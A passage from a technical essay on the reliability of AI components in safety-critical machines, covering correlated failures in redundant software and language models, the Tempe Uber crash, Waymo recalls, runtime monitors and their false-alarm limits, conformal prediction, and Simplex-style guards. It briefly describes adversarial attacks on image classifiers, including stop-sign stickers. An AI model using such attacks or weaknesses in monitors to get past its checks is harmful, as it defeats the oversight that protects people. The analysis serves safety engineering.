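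Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS from acting if they disagree substantially. Two sensors are enough because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. Knight and Leveson describe older systems that work the same way. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

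Comparing the two channels' outputs would not have saved Ariane 5, because the rocket had no safe way to continue without guidance. Comparison also does not help when both channels give the same wrong answer.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Since copies share their design errors, a designer might use N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job and the system combines the programs' outputs by vote. If the teams' mistakes were unrelated, the arithmetic for independent channels would apply to software too.

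Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Programs that passed 200 random tests entered the experiment. The researchers then ran each one on a million more tests and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

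Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates would imply about 126 if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of these two possibilities. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several faults that appeared in others. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They thought that some parts of a problem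 may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

The experiment used short programs, written mostly by students with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every application. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

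### How difficulty links failures

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why separately written programs might fail together. They considered all the programs that competent teams might write for one specification, and defined θ(x) as the fraction of these programs that fail on an input x. This fraction measures how difficult the input is.

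Now pick two programs at random. On the input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

P(one given program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. The first term, the squared mean, is what independence would predict. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur in practice. The teams need not communicate or copy from each other for their programs to fail together. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others.

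Suppose that 0.1% of inputs are hard, that each of two models independently fails on 10% of these, and that neither fails on the rest. Each model then fails with probability 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, or once in 10,000 inputs. Both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁵, or once in 100,000. Multiplying the two models' failure rates would give one in 100 million, which is a thousand times too low. Almost all of the joint failure rate comes from the variance in failure probability across inputs. If the first model fails, the input must be hard, so the second has a 10% chance of failing too.

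Voting among three such models makes failures between three and four times rarer than with a single model, whereas it would make them more than 3,000 times rarer if the models' errors were independent. On a hard input, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028, so the system fails on 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ of all inputs. If each model were wrong on 60% of hard inputs, the majority would be wrong on about 65% of them, and voting would make the system slightly worse.

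Eckhardt and Lee count every joint failure as a failure of the whole system, even if the wrong answers differ and a comparison could reveal the problem. They assume the system has no safe state. A machine that can safely stop when answers differ does better than their formula suggests, because only matching wrong answers go undetected.

The assumption that both programs come from the same population also matters. A designer can build two systems that have difficulty with different inputs, for example by using a camera in one and radar in the other. If the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, joint failures can be even rarer than they would be under independence. But the designer would have to show this for the dangerous inputs, and Butler and Finelli explain why tests cannot settle it. If three programs each fail once in a million runs and run once a second, the system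 failure rate under independence is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be between zero and roughly 10⁻² per hour. To rule out the higher rates, testers would have to show that joint failures are as rare as the target for the whole system, which takes as much testing as the redundancy was meant to avoid.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI models from different companies often learn from similar data, which is a reason to expect their errors to overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000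 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for factors such as a shared developer. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder for a second model to catch. Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

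These percentages overstate the problem somewhat. One wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, so wrong answers would match more often than random choice predicts. If an answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will also agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. And the percentages show how often wrong answers match, not how often two models fail on the same question. Still, matching wrong answers matter most to a comparison or a vote, since neither can detect them.

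*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured joint failure by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked for a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 never failed, a much better record than that of the students' programs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

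Many of the failing programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs from different companies' models and in all three languages. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

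Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Discarding it would have lowered the single-program average to 173. The 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex never failed, so any one of them would have beaten the average group.

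The gain was also modest across a wider range of tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems of middling difficulty, since nearly all the models solve the easy ones and fail the hardest. Voting among five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

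These experiments concern text and code, and the overlap may be larger or smaller for systems that interpret camera images. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that groups of perception systems are more reliable than their individual members, and they have little doubt that diversity generally helps. They object to putting a number on the benefit in a particular case. They write that it would be naive to claim that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will, when combined, fail once in 100 million. Collecting more of the hardest scenes does not seem to exhaust them, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set included anything like the Cruise accident.

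A designer can still use a second, different model the way a nuclear plant uses its limitation system, to reduce how often the last layer of protection has to act. That last layer has to be good enough without the second model.

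## How learned components fail without breaking, and how far this can be detected

When a neural network misreads a scene, usually nothing has broken, so comparing its output with that of an identical copy will not reveal the mistake. There is still a fault as Avižienis and colleagues define the term, perhaps in the training data or the specification, but testing every physical part of the machine would not find it.

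### Why a working network gives wrong answers

Training makes a network good at a measurable task, which only approximates what its designers want. Given n labelled examples, the training program looks for weights that make the average error small:

average error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's output for example i, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Unless engineers give some mistakes extra weight, mistaking a pedestrian for a lamp post counts as much as the reverse. A mistake on one example in a million hardly changes the average. So a network can do almost perfectly on its training task and still be dangerous.

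Extra weight helps only with mistakes that somebody has thought of, and nobody can write a complete specification of safe driving. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the traffic break, in which a California police car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass. Drivers who have never seen one usually slow down and stay behind, although no sign or road marking requires it. Hogan also asks what a driverless car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a road where it isn't allowed to go. Designers can add a rule for each such case, but there is no obvious limit to the number of cases.

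Rare situations would be a problem even with a perfect specification, because many kinds of rare scene can together be common. To use invented numbers, suppose that one kind of scene, such as a mattress sliding off a roof rack, appears in one camera frame in 10 million. A training set of a million frames then has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. That hardly matters for a single kind of scene, but if there are 10,000 equally rare kinds, one frame in 1,000 shows one of them, and the training set has no example of about 9,000 kinds.

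Distribution shift means that a machine operates on data unlike its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. It ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. Pneumonia was far more common in one training system's images than in the other's, and the researchers found that a network could tell almost perfectly which system an image came from. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because the network used an image's source as a clue to the diagnosis, which would not work at a different hospital system.

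Small changes to an input can also alter the output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 58% confidence. They altered the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the network labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99% confidence. The explanation they proposed is mostly addition. If somebody shifts every input to a unit by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the unit's weighted sum changes by

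ε × (number of inputs) × (average size of a weight)

A colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 inputs. If the weights average 0.01 in size and each input shifts by ε = 0.01 in the direction that raises the weighted sum, the sum rises by 15, which could easily reverse a decision.

Random noise rarely lines up with the weights like this, so getting the network to misclassify the panda took a deliberate attack. Such attacks can also work on physical objects. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their network classified it as a different sign in 85% of the frames filmed from a moving car. They attacked only a sign-reading network, whereas a complete driverless car might also use a map that marks the stop sign.

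### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no defect in the car's mechanical systems that could have affected its performance. The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

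| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
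| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It relied instead on the label, predicting that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and treating an unknown object as stationary. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have helped at first, because the software assigned no particular destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

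The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so they had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking. The pause was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The operator had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking could no longer prevent the collision. The system was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

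The car had time to stop. Its system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, building up to that rate over 1.4 seconds, and at the speed the car was travelling it needed roughly 42 metres to stop. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the woman and had already classified her as a bicycle, but it predicted that the bicycle would stay in the next lane.

Every step in this sequence followed from the system's design. The network's labels were wrong or unstable, and the software around it made the instability worse. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash.

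### Waymo's floods and closed lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis have detected dangers and still done the wrong thing. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and carried on at reduced speed. A monitor that checked only for missed objects would not have caught this failure. That day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. When it filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

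NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo told the regulator that its system had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different remedies, because the first is an error in setting priorities and the second is an error in perception.

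Waymo stopped its freeway service again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, all of them had new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported on 30 July that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days.

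The incursions began again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three came after a software update on 6 November that was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

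On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV also said that three cars had entered a closure on Highway 101 despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

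Waymo replied that the incidents the DMV cited had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway service in its other markets. Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The company and the DMV can both be right, because the company's figures cover harm across all its driving, while the DMV was worried about a hazard in one kind of place. Eleven incursions without a collision are weak evidence that incursions are safe. Even if each had carried a 24% chance of a collision, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none.

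Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

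As with the closed lanes, Waymo's fix for a school bus defect may have fallen short. Some of its cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes this defect as already remedied, but in November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the remedy had worked, since most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had installed it. An engineer can often confirm that an ordinary bug is fixed by showing that the faulty line of code is gone. Tests of a retrained network can show that it handles the scenes they include, but the next construction zone will look different from those scenes.

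### What a runtime monitor measures

Engineers can't remove all such failures in advance, so they also try to detect them as they happen. A runtime monitor estimates whether a learned component's output can be trusted. Its designers choose a score that should be high when the input is unfamiliar or the answer doubtful. They calculate the score for many ordinary inputs and set a threshold, for example the level that only 5% of those inputs exceed. In operation, the monitor calculates the score for each new input and raises an alarm if it is above the threshold. A guard can then override the machine's planned action.

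The simplest score comes from the network itself. A classifier produces a number z for each possible label and converts these numbers into values that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

If the numbers for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "lamp post" are 4, 1 and 0, the values are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (rounded). The monitor treats the largest value as the network's confidence and raises an alarm when that value is low.

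The values in this score must add up to 1 even if the camera sees a horse, so the network cannot output "none of these". A horse that shares a few features with a cyclist may therefore get a confident wrong label. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that, for a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move further from the training data in almost any direction.

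Out-of-distribution detection instead checks whether the input resembles the training data. One method records the activity inside the network for each training image and measures how far a new image's activity lies from the nearest recorded examples. Another trains a second network to compress and reconstruct ordinary images. This network should reconstruct unfamiliar kinds of images badly, so a large reconstruction error is a warning. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the second method in a driving simulator. Their monitor predicted 77% of the simulated car's misbehaviours, up to six seconds ahead.

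Engineers can also look for signs of failure by estimating a model's uncertainty. For example, they might train five networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their answers vary. The networks agree on familiar images because they learned the same thing from the data, but they may differ on unfamiliar ones. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) and found that such groups generally performed best on data that had shifted away from the training data. But every method's estimates became less reliable as the shift grew, which is when they matter most for monitoring. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on the same wrong answer.

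Published detection rates vary widely with the test. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then showed it photographs from another collection. With the threshold set so that 5% of familiar pictures caused a false alarm, the network's confidence alone detected 65% of the unfamiliar pictures, and their improved score detected 96%. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the same familiar pictures, a different network and six unfamiliar collections. At the same false-alarm rate, confidence alone detected 49% on average, and their score detected 67% without extra training.

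Detection is harder when unfamiliar things look like familiar ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a comparison of many methods. One of the better methods rated an unfamiliar image as less familiar than a familiar one about 96% of the time when the two kinds of image were very different, but only about 78% of the time when they were similar. Guessing would achieve 50%. A lane closed by cones looks much like an open lane, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to construction zones.

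Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge monitors by how many of a network's wrong answers they catch, rather than by how well they spot unfamiliar inputs, which aren't necessarily dangerous. A network may correctly recognise a pedestrian in a costume it has never seen and still overlook one in an ordinary coat. Their experiments showed that a monitor could be very good at spotting unfamiliar images and still give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor best at spotting them was not always the best at catching wrong answers.

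### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one by replacing a single answer with a set that has a chosen probability of containing the right one.

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each example a score for how badly the network did on it, such as 1 minus the confidence that the network gave to the correct label.
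3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score would be q or less.

The set C(X) for a new input X then contains the correct label Y with probability

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose n = 999 and α = 0.01. Then q is the 990th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the first 990. The argument works for any network, but a bad one produces larger sets. If the set contains both "lamp post" and "pedestrian", the car can behave as if a pedestrian were there, and an unusually large set can serve as an alarm.

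The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the new example and the n earlier ones would be equally likely in any order. Distribution shift, one of the situations for which people want a monitor, violates this assumption. If engineers collected their 999 examples in dry weather and the car is now in snow, the new score will probably be among the highest, and the 99% guarantee no longer holds.

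Even without shift, the 99% is an average over all inputs. A system could be right 99.9% of the time by day and 91% of the time at night, and if a tenth of the driving is at night, the average is still 99%. Guaranteeing a very small error rate also takes a lot of data. Position (n + 1)(1 − α) exists only if n is at least 1/α − 1, so an error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 labelled examples. With fewer, the method has to include every possible label.

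Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped exchangeability by adjusting the error setting after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. The next sets grow after a miss and shrink slightly after a success. Over a long period, the error rate approaches α however the data change. This works well for forecasting when the true outcome is soon known. But a car that overlooks a pedestrian may detect the error only when it hits them, and misses can still cluster when the weather changes, even if the long-run error rate is good.

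### Comparing whole batches of data

A gradual change may be invisible in any single image but clear over many. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) use this in *SafeML*, which compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. The system collects a batch of inputs that the network has given the same label, and for each measured feature, such as brightness, it works out what fraction of the batch falls below each possible value. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between this curve and the corresponding curve for the training data:

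D = max |F_training(x) − F_recent(x)|

If 30% of training images but 55% of recent ones are darker than a certain level, the distance D between the two sets is at least 0.25. The system accepts the network's answers when D is small, and can collect more data or call on a person when D is large. Computing D doesn't require the correct labels, which nobody has during operation.

This comparison is slow because it needs many images. With a large training set and n independent recent images, D exceeds about 1.63/√n by chance only 1% of the time. For 100 images that threshold is 0.16, so smaller shifts can't be distinguished from chance variation. Reliably detecting a gap of 0.02 would take around 10,000 images, or 17 minutes at ten frames a second. Successive frames are also nearly identical, so 100 of them contain much less information than 100 independent images. A batch comparison can detect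 fog or a lens that is getting dirty, but it could hardly have helped in Tempe, where the woman was in view for 5.6 seconds.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor is much better than those in the image tests. It catches 99% of dangerous errors and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless frames, and the network makes one dangerous error per million frames. In 100 million frames there are 100 dangerous errors, of which the monitor catches 99. The other frames, nearly 100 million of them, produce about 100,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are genuine is

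99 / (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. At ten frames a second, a false alarm comes every 100 seconds, while a dangerous error comes about once in 28 hours. With the 5% false-alarm rate used in the image tests, there would be a false alarm every two seconds. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

A car that made an emergency stop every 100 seconds would be useless, and dangerous to anyone behind it. Designers therefore raise the threshold for stopping, which lets more real errors through, delay the response, as Uber did, or make the response milder. Slowing down a little is much less disruptive than stopping, so a car can do it on weak evidence. Waymo's summer update, for example, slowed cars that might be in a construction zone.

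Checking across several frames can remove many false alarms. If the monitor acts only after three alarms in a row, and false alarms in different frames are independent, the probability of a false response is 0.001³, or one in a billion. At ten frames a second, that is about one false response every three years. Detection falls only to 0.99³, or 97%, and the response comes 0.2 seconds later, during which a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres.

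But frames a tenth of a second apart are far from independent. The puddle that set off a false alarm in one frame is still there in the next. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the following frame, three in a row occur about once every 13 minutes instead of once in three years. Missed errors persist in the same way. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian in grey clothes against a grey wall may do so for thirty frames in a row, and the monitor may miss the error each time.

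A sequence of frames contains information that a single frame lacks. Real objects don't vanish or turn from vehicles into bicycles, so a monitor can raise an alarm when labels or positions are inconsistent between frames. The labels in Tempe changed repeatedly over four seconds, and such a check could have signalled the car to slow down well before the collision. The check would miss mistakes that stay the same from frame to frame. It would also react to many distant or half-hidden objects whose labels flicker harmlessly, so its designers would face the same trade-off with false alarms.

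### Can unfamiliar inputs be detected in principle?

Better methods will improve the detection rates, but there are limits to what any method can learn from familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied these limits in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They considered algorithms that see only familiar examples during training and must then both classify familiar inputs and reject unfamiliar ones. For a detector h, the total risk is

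R(h) = (1 − w) × R_in(h) + w × R_out(h)

where R_in is the error on familiar inputs, R_out the error on unfamiliar ones, and w the weight given to the unfamiliar ones. They call the problem learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best detector available to it, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that, apart from trivial cases, no algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to approach the best detector for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. The difficulty is easiest to see when the two kinds of data overlap. Suppose 1% of a car's training images show dense fog. In one city, half of the unfamiliar scenes the car will meet also look like dense fog, so the best detector rejects foggy images. In another city, none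 of them do, so the best detector accepts foggy images. The training data are the same for both cities, so an algorithm has to make the same choice in both and will be wrong in one. More training images won't help because they contain no information about the unfamiliar scenes.

Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility results for cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detectors have limited complexity. Without overlap, the problem becomes learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the algorithm can choose from a rich enough family of detectors. A digital camera technically meets the first condition, but a one-megapixel colour camera can produce more than 10^7,000,000 different images, so this is of little practical help.

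Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that these results are more pessimistic than experience with real detectors. They argue that this is partly because the results require uniform learnability, meaning that a single number of training examples must be enough for every distribution under consideration. If the number may depend on the distribution, several of the impossible cases become possible, and they give algorithms for them. This improves the theory more than it helps with a safety guarantee, because an engineer would still need to know how many examples are enough for the roads where the car will drive, and that number depends on an unknown distribution.

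Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise the methods themselves in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two, but its training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. If a picture of an aeroplane contains a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence. A monitor that relies on that network's confidence or internal features can miss the aeroplane for the same reason, so it shares a cause of failure with the component it is meant to check.

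## Guards that override an AI's actions

A guard has a narrower function than a runtime monitor. It checks each action the AI proposes and replaces any that would lead to danger. Nobody needs to find the AI's unknown faults, however many there are, provided that the guard can recognise dangerous actions and always has a safe one to substitute.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the best-known design for such a guard, the Simplex architecture. The AI is the primary controller, and engineers assume nothing about its quality. A backup controller does one simple thing, such as braking in a straight line, and engineers verify it by conventional methods. A monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe, and a switch selects which controller's command reaches the motors and brakes.

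The monitor has to account for future danger as well as present danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore checks whether the machine is in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep it safe from then on. For a car approaching a wall, these are the states in which it can still brake in time.

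The system repeats four steps, usually many times a second:

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses a model of the machine's motion to predict the state that this action would lead to by the next step.
3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the switch passes on the AI's action unchanged.
4. If it is not, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

A short proof shows that a machine that starts in the recoverable set stays in it. If the switch passes on the AI's action, the next state is in the set because the monitor has just checked it. If the switch uses the backup, the next state is also in the set, because the backup can keep the machine safe from any state in it. The same argument applies to every later step. The proof does not depend on how the AI works, so a company can retrain the AI without repeating the proof.

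Finding the recoverable set is the hard part. A simple formula describes it for a car approaching a wall, but for an aircraft with many interacting variables, engineers often cannot calculate it in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. It checks that the manoeuvre breaks no safety rule on the way and ends in one of a few conditions that engineers already know to be safe. For example, a car could stop in a safe place, an aeroplane could fly in circles, and a spacecraft could coast in an orbit that keeps clear of other objects.

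With simulation, the backup no longer needs to be reliable. Whenever the simulation finds a safe way out, the computer stores it. If the backup later fails to find another, the machine follows the stored one. This works only if the simulation matches reality, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that its errors may grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

### A braking guard

The distance a car needs in order to stop is

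distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. At 25 metres per second (56 mph), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 12.5 metres before it begins to slow and another 52 while braking, or about 65 metres in all. A guard built on this formula lets the AI drive as it likes while the road ahead is clear for more than 65 metres. It brakes as hard as it can when the AI's next action would leave less than that.

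On a slippery road, the car may be able to slow at only 3 metres per second squared, and the total rises to about 117 metres. Suppose the designers assumed 6. The guard measures the distance to an obstacle perfectly and begins to brake at 65 metres, exactly as designed. When the delay is over, 52 metres remain, and the car reaches the obstacle at

√(25² − 2 × 3 × 52) ≈ 18 metres per second

or about 40 mph. No part has broken and the proof contains no mistake, but the proof was about a car that can slow at 6 metres per second squared.

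Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish changes in what a car can do from changes that make the safety rules stricter. When a car loses grip, it can recover from fewer states, even though the obstacle hasn't moved. A parked van that hides part of the pavement doesn't affect the brakes, but the car now has to allow for a pedestrian behind the van. A guard can adapt to either change only if another part of the system detects it. Zheng and colleagues find that engineers usually back up their methods for physical hazards with formal guarantees, but rely mostly on testing for methods that handle unfamiliar situations.

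Designers could avoid the problem by having the guard always assume a slippery road. With 65 metres of clear road, the guard would then limit the car to 18 metres per second (41 mph) instead of 25, even on a dry day. This would still not cover ice, where the car might decelerate at only 1 metre per second squared and need 325 metres to stop from 25 metres per second.

### Intervening gradually

A Simplex guard either leaves the AI alone or takes over completely. Near the edge of the recoverable set it may switch back and forth rapidly, which wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. A control barrier function makes the intervention smoother. It is a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The guard permits a command u only if

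∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

In this condition, f(x) is the rate at which the state would change if the command were zero, and g(x) is the command's effect on that rate. The gradient ∇h(x) gives the rate at which h changes with each part of the state, so the left side is the rate at which the safety margin h changes over time. Designers choose the function α, which is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. If the condition always holds, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there.

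The guard picks the permitted command closest to the one the AI proposed. Designers have to prove that, for the h they have chosen, the brakes or motors can always carry out at least one permitted command.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the margin can be h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the obstacle and b the strongest braking available. (This leaves out the delay.) If u is the car's acceleration and α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes

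u ≤ b × (0.5h/v − 1)

With b = 6 metres per second squared and a speed of 25 metres per second, the guard permits the following:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| 102 m | 50 m | Hold its speed or slow down |
| 77 m | 25 m | Brake at 3 m/s² or more |
| 52 m | 0 m | Brake at 6 m/s² |

The drawback of a smooth intervention is that it begins earlier. A switching guard with the same brakes would not intervene until 52 metres. Designers can replace the 0.5 with a larger number, which makes the guard act later and more abruptly.

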